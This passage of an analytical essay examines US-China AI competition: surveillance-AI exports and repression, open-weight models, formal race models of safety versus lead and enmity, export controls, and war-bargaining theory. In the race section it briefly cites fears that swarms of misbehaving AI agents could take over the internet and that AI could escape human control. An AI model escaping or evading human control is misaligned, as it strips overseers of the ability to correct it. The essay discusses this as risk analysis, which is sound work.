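Beraja and colleagues did not trace the whole loop, and they describe the new products as mostly small inventions. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its progress in AI. Their contract data end in 2019, before language models became important, and they could not tell whether the gains in facial recognition slowed progress in other kinds of AI. They also point out that democracies have loops of their own. American military research, for example, helped create the internet.

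### Who buys surveillance AI

Security contracts in areas with unrest also roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting, although only about 1 percent of the companies that won such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists, covers 1,636 deals worldwide from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

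Mature democracies actually bought more surveillance AI than other countries, probably in large part because they are richer. But China and the United States sold to different customers:

| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

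To allow for differences in wealth and trade, the economists compared these deals with sales of other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. On this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI. For American surveillance AI, the difference was close to zero. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern. The limits that Microsoft, IBM and Google placed on their own sales apparently did not explain it either, because the Chinese pattern was already visible, though weaker, before the first of those limits in 2018.

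Unrest was linked to purchases of surveillance AI abroad, as it was in China. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was about seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Mature democracies showed no such increase, and purchases from the United States did not rise with unrest. Purchases also did not rise in the years before the unrest, which is consistent with governments responding to it. But there was no equivalent of the weather test for these purchases, so something else could explain the link. For example, a new leader might both provoke protests and order cameras.

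The claim that these imports make countries less free matters most to the values contest but has the weakest support. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in times of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Beraja and colleagues think governments seeking more control probably bought surveillance systems and weakened elections as parts of the same effort, so they do not interpret the decline as an effect of the technology. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is less certain. Mature democracies that bought the Chinese products showed no clear decline.

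The economists also found that one of the 21 heavier importers later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter ones. If the imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

### Liberal buyers and American suppliers

The most detailed count of governments that use surveillance AI is more than four years old. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) found it in 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. Chinese surveillance technology was in use in more than 80 countries. An undated Comparitech survey, *Facial recognition around the world*, suggests that use has become more common, with three-quarters of governments using facial recognition on a large scale. Comparitech is a consumer website, so this figure deserves some caution.

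Counts like these show that surveillance AI is not limited to authoritarian states, but they don't show that all governments use it alike. Feldstein's dataset, the *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022), does not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses. It therefore includes a country where one city tests a few cameras under a judge's supervision as well as China, which tracks almost the whole Uyghur population.

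Britain, a liberal state, is expanding its use of facial recognition. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, police in London scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026 and made 44 arrests from the scans, or one for every 39,000. In May they used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. A study covered by Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* includes six systems from democracies and autocracies, among them Britain's facial recognition vans and an American network of cameras that read license plates. A future government with fewer scruples would inherit this equipment. For now, though, British people can read the figures, challenge the police in court and vote out the politicians responsible.

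American companies also helped build China's surveillance system. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, reported an Associated Press investigation based on tens of thousands of leaked emails and documents. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told the Associated Press that "everything was built on American tech". In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese state-owned defense contractor, on the "Golden Shield", the main national policing system. One of Huadi's blueprints listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until American sanctions ended the work.

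IBM and other companies replied that they had obeyed all applicable laws and export controls. Sales slowed considerably after 2019, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the American products, but Kang found that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese policing systems. American parts were common in Chinese police systems during the years the economists studied, so these parts probably contributed to the effects on unrest.

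American courts are now unlikely to discourage such sales. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, had sued the American company Cisco, alleging that it helped Chinese police find and persecute them. The Supreme Court ended the case in June 2026 (Sherman, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, 2026). David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had supported the plaintiffs, warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that the ruling makes it harder to hold companies liable for complicity in abuses overseas.

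Many governments avoid depending on either the United States or China. According to Feldstein, Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build "safe cities", used Google and Microsoft for cloud computing, and bought surveillance systems from Britain's BAE and facial-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic from a Canadian company.

Some of these purchases achieved little. The Pakistani city of Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein consulted in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as mostly "security theater". But crime figures are a poor measure of political control, since a system that fails to stop burglaries may still help the police find a known opposition leader. Feldstein quotes the political scientist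 Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". The later trade study provides much better evidence about who buys the technology, but only a little more about the effects.

### Cheap open-weight models

Chinese language models now spread much faster than surveillance systems ever did, though downloads and surveillance deals are very different measures. Fortune counted 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, while the economists found 250 Chinese surveillance deals over 14 years. A surveillance deal typically costs millions of dollars and puts cameras on the street. A download is free, one developer's automated system can make thousands of them, and many of the models go unused.

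Open-weight models also fit the loop poorly because their supplier gets little in return. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing and sends it no data. Alibaba may still gain indirectly if developers who are used to Qwen later rent its cloud services.

Adoption of Chinese open-weight models could have political effects in at least two ways. It could influence what people read, since some of Beijing's preferred answers remain in the models after others retrain them. It could also help the police with surveillance. An agency that wants to search millions of private messages for signs of dissent can download a capable model, adapt it to the local language and run it in secret, without signing a contract that a journalist might discover. But an American open-weight model would also work, so this risk comes more from cheap, capable models in general than from Chinese ones.

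No published study seems to show that adopting these models has led users to think better of the Chinese government or led their governments to censor more. The existing tests measure only what the models write. Such a study would be hard to do because download totals don't show who uses a model or for what, and people often don't know which model a service uses. As with cameras, it would also be hard to isolate the models' effect, because governments that already want more control may be the most eager to adopt them. Since the models are so new, the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that the effects are small.

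### Where one side's gain is the other's loss

The well-supported part of the loop is mostly about how China governs itself. When the police in a Chinese city prevent a protest, they harm the people who wanted to protest, but they don't make Americans less free or less safe. Americans have good moral reasons to object, and the US government can act on them without China's consent by restricting what American companies sell to the Chinese police. Similarly, facial recognition in London is for British voters and courts to control. Neither case requires an agreement between the United States and China or prevents one on other matters.

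Sales to other countries involve more direct rivalry. If Huawei wins a contract, an American competitor loses it, and China may gain influence. But an American sale does not necessarily advance liberal values. If an American company had built the Saudi "safe cities", the Saudi police would still have the cameras. The buyer's own institutions probably matter more than the seller's nationality. Feldstein expects fewer abuses where strong laws protect privacy and citizens can hold officials to account. Liberal governments can support such laws abroad and attach conditions to their own companies' sales, whatever China does. A joint promise with China not to supply abusive police forces would achieve more, but Beijing would be very unlikely to agree because it holds that outsiders should not interfere in another state's "social order".

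There is little evidence that police contracts are also helping China to catch up in frontier models. The economists studied facial recognition, and DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. If the contracts were helping, the premise would be a much stronger argument against cooperation, because repression in Xinjiang would then affect the balance of power. That would especially alarm anyone who thinks a decisive lead is within reach.

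American officials who accept the premise therefore have a good reason to refuse joint research on tracking people or predicting protests, and to refuse any exchange of data for that research. They have much less reason to refuse work that doesn't give Chinese surveillance companies contracts or footage.

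## How fear of a rival's victory reduces safety in a race

If the first country to build very powerful AI can impose its will on all the others, its values may prevail for as long as it keeps that power. People who think one country could gain this much power have a strong reason to hurry, which leaves less time for precautions. A government may also accept a high risk of an accident if it thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad.

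### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for fearing a rival's victory in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was in the Gulf War of 1991, when 292 coalition soldiers and at least 20,000 Iraqis died. The leading country might even be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them.

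The winner could also make its rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robots that always obey would remove that threat, and AI systems could check every citizen for dissent. Aschenbrenner favors democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes, so his argument doesn't require American values to be correct.

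Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead makes AI safer. Developers might need to slow down for six months at a critical moment, which they could do if their country led by two years but not if it led by only two months. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break it and race to superintelligence. He wants the United States to win first and then enforce safety rules on everyone else.

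Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from adversaries, gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, develops the plan and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. China could therefore join only by changing how it governs, which the Communist Party would probably see as a demand to surrender.

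By September Amodei was also worried about the speed of AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought another year or two of safety work could greatly reduce such dangers, and he proposed slowing down in three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

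*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes and criticizes the proposal's limit, which is that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows. Amodei warns that if they slow down more, China could pull ahead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and supported talks with China alongside continued export controls. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said in December that he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

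Others reject even a modest slowdown. The Center for American Progress reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who thinks delaying American models by even a month could put American leadership at risk.

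The American lead is some months, much shorter than the years in most of these scenarios, though Aschenbrenner thinks it could be enough if AI starts improving itself very rapidly. Bauschard objects that a better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories and trained people. This is a good objection to the idea of quick conquest, but a weaker one for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it would obey Beijing.

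Even a decisive American lead might not protect liberal values. In the June essay, Amodei himself warns that powerful AI could let a government or a company seize power by surprise, and he wants new legal limits on the American state. A decisive lead is possible, though far from certain, and believing in one is enough for a government to start taking risks.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up in a race of this kind. In the model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

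A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it:

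1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D* to win.
2. Winning is then worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the leader's chance of success times the value that the runner-up puts on it.
4. The runner-up is indifferent when *s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*. Solving this gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

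If *D*/*e* is greater than 1, the leader simply takes full precautions.

For example, a lead of 0.2 is enough to offset the slowdown from a fifth of full precautions. If enmity is 0.2, a leader with this lead can be completely safe, because the runner-up gains nothing by winning with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

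Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, either change raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Nobody knows how to convert an eight-month lead into a number or how to measure Beijing's enmity, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they are useful for showing that safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity.

Amodei's limit on slowing down closely resembles the case where enmity is 1. Safety then equals *D*, so the leader can use its whole lead for precautions but no more. With an enmity of 0.5, it can put twice as much into precautions, because the runner-up would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win recklessly. So the limit is right if Beijing thinks an American victory would be as bad as a disaster, and too strict if Beijing is less afraid.

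Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the runner-up's. While American companies are clearly ahead, their safety therefore depends more on how much Beijing fears an American victory than on how much Americans fear China. Aschenbrenner describes how the winner could destroy its rival's nuclear forces, then argues that the winner must be the United States. Chinese officials can read this too, which is a good reason to put Beijing's enmity close to 1.

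Some Americans talk as if their enmity were at least that high. The investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Taken literally, this means a Chinese victory is a greater risk than any accident. The model doesn't cover enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

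### Export controls and diplomacy

Both hawks and doves can use the formula, since export controls aim to raise *D* and diplomacy aims to lower *e*. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

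But a policy can affect both the lead and enmity. Suppose that export controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. Safety falls from 0.40 to 0.33 despite the larger lead. The controls would have improved safety only if enmity had stayed below 0.75.

So far, export controls have produced a much larger lead in hardware than in models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Chinese laboratories nevertheless stayed close to the frontier, which Anthropic blames partly on smuggled chips and data centers abroad. Stricter enforcement might therefore increase the lead considerably, but Chinese developers might again find ways to manage with less computing power.

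Beijing resents the chip controls. When Amodei asked Washington in a September essay not to sell powerful chips to China, the Chinese commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation on pacing AI development while openly trying to widen the American lead.

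In the model, however, enmity is how bad a government thinks losing the race would be, and a government can be furious about chip controls and still think that losing would be tolerable. Controls raise enmity if they convince Beijing that the United States would use a victory to hold China down for good. If Beijing already believes this, controls can't raise its enmity much. An increase from 0.9 to the maximum of 1 is only 11 percent, and almost any larger percentage gain in the lead would outweigh it. So the case for controls is strongest if Chinese fear is already near its maximum, and weaker if that fear is moderate and could still grow.

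Enmity can fall even if the two countries don't share political values. A government that dislikes its rival's political system may still accept losing if it expects the winner to leave it alone. Each side could also promise in advance to share its gains if it wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study such promises among companies. These promises would probably help less between states, because a share of the profits does little to reassure a government that expects military domination.

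In the model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a binding agreement to take full precautions would raise the value of the outcome from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the runner-up. But the runner-up could get 0.8 by secretly cutting its safety and winning, so the leader would need a way to check that it was complying. According to the Patriot Post, Amodei also wants any international agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic.

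With an enmity of 1, the runner-up places no value on the leader's success, so it gains nothing from the agreement if it is sure to lose. It would gain if it thought it might still win. Some uncertainty about who will win may therefore make a deal easier.

### What the two sides know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk for teams that don't know everyone's capabilities. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, each with a capability that falls at random between 0 and 1:

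| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when neither team knows how capable either one is. Cutting safety a little then improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut a lot to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk. When every team knows all the capabilities and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent.

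When nobody knows who is ahead, each team's own enmity towards its rival affects its choice about safety. The American and Chinese governments may be closer to this situation, since estimates of the American lead vary and either side could make a breakthrough. If so, American fear of China reduces safety too.

Openness about capabilities looks safer in a later model than in the Armstrong model, where the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) describes races in which a small advantage can bring only a slightly better chance of victory. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage nearly settles the result. States compete less when they discover that the gap between them is large,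 but cut safety drastically when they discover that it is small.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety. American officials who exaggerate Chinese progress to win support for AI spending could therefore make accidents more likely. But publishing even an accurate estimate could be dangerous if it showed that the two sides were nearly level and if both believed a lead could be decisive. Warnings about accidents avoid this problem, because a government can usually describe what went wrong without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough.

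### Races with more than one prize

The race model's weakest assumption is probably that there is a single winner. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best AI model while the other has more AI in its factories, and that the best model in September may not be the best in October. A company that loses one round can try again, which makes losing less frightening. But even a race with many stages can push a laggard to take risks.

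*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this with a game in which falling behind drives players to choose unsafe development over safe development. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6 if no disaster wipes out the winnings, while the safe rival gets 5.4. Whatever the rival does, a player does better by being unsafe if the chance of disaster is below about 52 percent, and by being safe if it is above about 92 percent. Between those levels, each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

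These numbers depend on the prizes in the game, in which only the unsafe player bears the risk. If a disaster would harm both countries, each would gain less from being careful alone.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivalry is only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A capable trailing state facing a very hostile rival has less reason to wait. China's laboratories are capable, so which case applies may depend on how hostile the rivalry is.

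This model partly supports the hawks, since keeping a laggard weak can keep it cautious. But a larger lead isn't always better for cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. If a country used export controls to build an enormous lead, its rival might no longer accept this deal, or the country itself might no longer want to offer it.

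### Whether safety research helps

All of this assumes that safety work slows development, and it often does. Testing a model for another month delays its release, and computers running safety experiments can't also train the next model. *To regulate or not* (2019) models both effects in a race with many rounds, where careful developers spend more and move more slowly. But some precautions make a product better. Customers don't want an agent that attacks other companies' computers, for example, so a developer that prevents this may sell more. Developers have a commercial reason to take such precautions, so states don't need to agree on them.

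When precautions do slow developers down, research can reduce the delay. In the Armstrong model, halving the delay from every precaution has the same effect as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 percent. This calculation holds only if both sides use the faster methods, so the leader would have a selfish reason to share them.

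Other safety research can backfire because it makes recklessness less dangerous. Suppose a new technique gives a team with no precautions a 10 percent chance of avoiding disaster, instead of none, and cuts the risk for every other team by a tenth. The runner-up is then willing to take fewer precautions. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its own precautions from 0.40 to 0.29, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 64 percent. A much better technique, which gave a team with no precautions a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster, would still lower the overall chance of disaster to 40 percent.

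Governments that want to exchange safety practices should look first for methods that make careful work faster, such as quicker tests for dangerous abilities. A technique that only makes an untested model slightly less likely to cause a disaster could tempt both sides to skip the tests.

Safety research alone may also not end a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, and the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of progress in safety. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the companies to agree on a moderate pace. But racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as the companies can develop AI at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and a moderate pace are stable, so the result depends partly on what each company expects the other to do.

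### Whether a shared disaster deters racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the threat of a common catastrophe can fail to make rivals careful. If each side would suffer the same harm from the catastrophe whether it moved first or waited, the harm cancels out of the comparison between the two choices. Each side then races as if the danger did not exist, however severe the catastrophe would be.

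This reasoning holds only if waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. A government that expects its rival to deploy an unsafe system next month anyway may well reason this way. But if its own restraint would give both sides time to fix the system, the two choices carry different risks, and the government can no longer leave the catastrophe out of the comparison. In the Armstrong model, for example, the danger restrains the runner-up because it has to accept a higher risk of disaster to win.

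*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that racing isn't in a country's own interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can. Advocates of racing to it see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that these advocates overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If Beijing is partly reacting to Washington, an American slowdown would also slow China to some extent, whereas Bessent treats China's speed as fixed in his statement.

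*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of the race helps to create the dangerous world it describes. That is plausible where racing and pacing are both stable, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too. This doesn't mean one side should slow down on trust. In the 2026 experiment, a player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival could expect 5.4 points instead of 59. A government that fears a loss of that size will want to see its rival slowing down before giving up much of its own lead.

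## Allison's thesis that shifts in power lead to war

A government that expects to lose the race for AI can cut its precautions, but it can also use force before its rival becomes too strong to resist. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, uses the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the general danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Like realists writing about the US-China rivalry, he attributes the danger more to power than to political values, but he locates it in changes in power.

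### The thesis and its sixteen cases

Thucydides, an Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, blamed the long war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. In a 2012 newspaper article that Popik quotes in *Thucydides Trap*, Allison called "rise and fear" the "two crucial variables" in that remark.

In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison gives three reasons why a shift in power is dangerous. China is moving into positions that Americans regard as their own. The ruling power becomes fearful and the rising one arrogant, so each sees hostility in whatever the other does. Politicians are also under pressure not to look softer than their competitors on national security. In these conditions an accident or a third party can start a war that neither side wants, as the assassination of an Austrian archduke did in 1914.

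Allison's evidence is the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a list of sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology*, the Harvard team looked for every case in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. It took its judgments from leading histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. A power could "rule" a region, such as western Europe, or a domain, such as the sea. A conflict counted as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The team set no such threshold for a shift in power, because there is no agreed way to measure national power.

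Allison does not think war is inevitable. The Belfer Center's page on his 2017 book, *Destined for War*, calls war the most likely outcome of such rivalries but says the book's purpose is to prevent it.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Fear doesn't fully explain a war. Wars are expensive, so two governments that can foresee the likely result would both gain by agreeing to a similar settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995) used a simple model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to show that such deals exist under very broad conditions.

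Suppose a ruling power and a rising power dispute something with a total value of 1, such as influence over East Asia. In a war, the ruling power would win everything with probability *p* and otherwise lose everything. Whoever won, each side would also lose *c* from the fighting.

1. War is worth *p* − *c* to the ruling power and 1 − *p* − *c* to the rising power.
2. A peaceful deal gives *x* to the ruling power and 1 − *x* to the rising power.
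3. The ruling power prefers the deal to war if *x* is more than *p* − *c*. The rising power prefers it if *x* is less than *p* + *c*.
4. Any deal between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* is therefore better than war for both.

This set of deals is the bargaining range. If the ruling power has a 0.7 chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

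Opposed values can narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, because Fearon measures a state's losses from war relative to what it hopes to gain. A government that hates its rival's political system may think victory is worth more casualties. But some of these settlements remain as long as war harms both sides.

The model assumes that leaders don't like gambling with their countries and that they can divide what they dispute. Some disputes, such as who governs Taiwan, look impossible to divide, but Fearon thinks states can usually get around this with payments or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that if both sides could be trusted to accept the result, even a lottery would be better for them than a war with the same chances of winning.

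Governments can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If both were certain of victory, each would value war at 0.9, and no division of a prize worth 1 could give both that much. They can't easily correct such mistakes by talking, since each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the war of 1904, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan could not change their minds by saying its forces were good, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

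### How a fast shift in power can rule out a deal

Even governments that agree about their relative strength may have a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both now but one would later have reason to break it. A rising power would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know this promise will be worthless once the rising power is dominant.

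Suppose the ruling power has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.4 chance later. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the present accounts for 10 percent of the total value.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the ruling power.
2. To prevent this, the rising power can give up everything today, which is worth 0.1.
3. Later, the rising power would win a war with a chance of 0.6, so it won't accept less than 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. It can credibly promise the ruling power only the other half, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
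4. The best possible peace is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 to the ruling power, and it fights.

Both sides would have been better off dividing everything 70 to 30 forever than fighting, but the rising power can't commit to keeping that split. A deal becomes possible if the ruling power's later chance of winning is above about 0.46. If that chance is 0.5 instead of 0.4, for example, the best peace is worth 0.64 to the ruling power, which is enough for a deal.

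Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would together lose by fighting, so the speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the ruling power's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in three equal steps, the rising power has three periods to make generous concessions. If each period counts for a tenth of the value that remains, the best peace is worth about 0.64 to the ruling power, and it has no reason to fight.

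These figures assume that the rising power is as generous as it can credibly be. In Fearon's version, it takes as much as it can, leaving the ruling power only what a later war would be worth. Peace is then worth 0.37 to the ruling power if its chance of winning a later war is 0.4, and 0.46 if that chance is 0.5, so the ruling power fights in both cases.

In Fearon's account, a declining power fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. It can have this fear even if it doesn't expect an attack. An American or Chinese government could reason this way about AI.

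Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, war settles the dispute permanently, but real wars often don't. Germany lost a war in 1918 and was powerful enough to start another in 1939. A strike on a rival's data centers might only delay its AI by a year or two and leave it angrier, so the strike would be worth much less than the 0.6 in the example.

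### Whether AI makes shifts faster or harder to see

Power based on economic growth usually shifts slowly. *Averting the Grandest Collision of all time* (Allison, 2023) reports that China's economy grew from half to three-quarters the size of the American one during Xi Jinping's first decade in office. If AI speeds up military progress as much as Aschenbrenner expects, power could shift much faster, although most new weapons would still need factories and trained people. Nobody has shown that AI has so far changed either country's odds by close to the 24 percentage points the example requires.

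AI could also reverse the roles in Allison's thesis. China has been the rising power for decades, but if the American lead in AI became decisive, China would be the declining power, and Beijing, rather than Washington, would have a reason to act early.

In 1941, Japan was a rising power that depended on imported oil. When the United States cut off the supply in August, Japanese leaders saw a threat to their regime's survival, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December. American officials knew the embargo would cause hostility, but not how much risk Japan would take. Export controls on AI chips are much milder, since China's economy can run without the best chips. But if Beijing concluded that the controls would soon leave it helpless, it might sabotage data centers or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

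Nuclear weapons reduce this danger by making war far more destructive. In the example, raising what each side loses by fighting from 0.1 to only 0.15 makes fighting worth 0.55 and the best peace 0.595, so a deal is possible again. AI progress would therefore be most dangerous if it seemed to let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces and escape retaliation.

A large advantage from attacking first can also eliminate every stable deal. If each side would lose a tenth of the value of what is in dispute by fighting, no deal is stable when striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points compared with being attacked. AI could create such an advantage in cyberwar, where an attacker might disable a rival's defenses in minutes. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since even the leaders of 1914 did not reason that way until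 late in the crisis. But these advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. Czechoslovakia was one in 1938, and AI chips may be one now, because selling them to a rival can strengthen its position in later negotiations. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting their deal without fighting. A concession is dangerous when it causes a sudden jump in power. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, the jump must raise the receiver's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Chip sales seem to shift power gradually, unless they help a country reach a threshold such as building AI that can improve itself.

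AI progress is harder to observe than most military progress. Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centers, but they can't show what a data center's computers are doing, and a company can keep its best model secret. A government may also be unable to prove its strength safely. If it demonstrates a cyberweapon, for example, its rival can fix the weakness the weapon exploits.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that large, rapid shifts in power mostly come from deliberate military investments, such as nuclear programs. When a rival can see the investment, its threat to attack usually deters the state from investing. When the investment is hard to see, the rival may attack on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A secret AI project could lead a rival to make the same kind of mistake.

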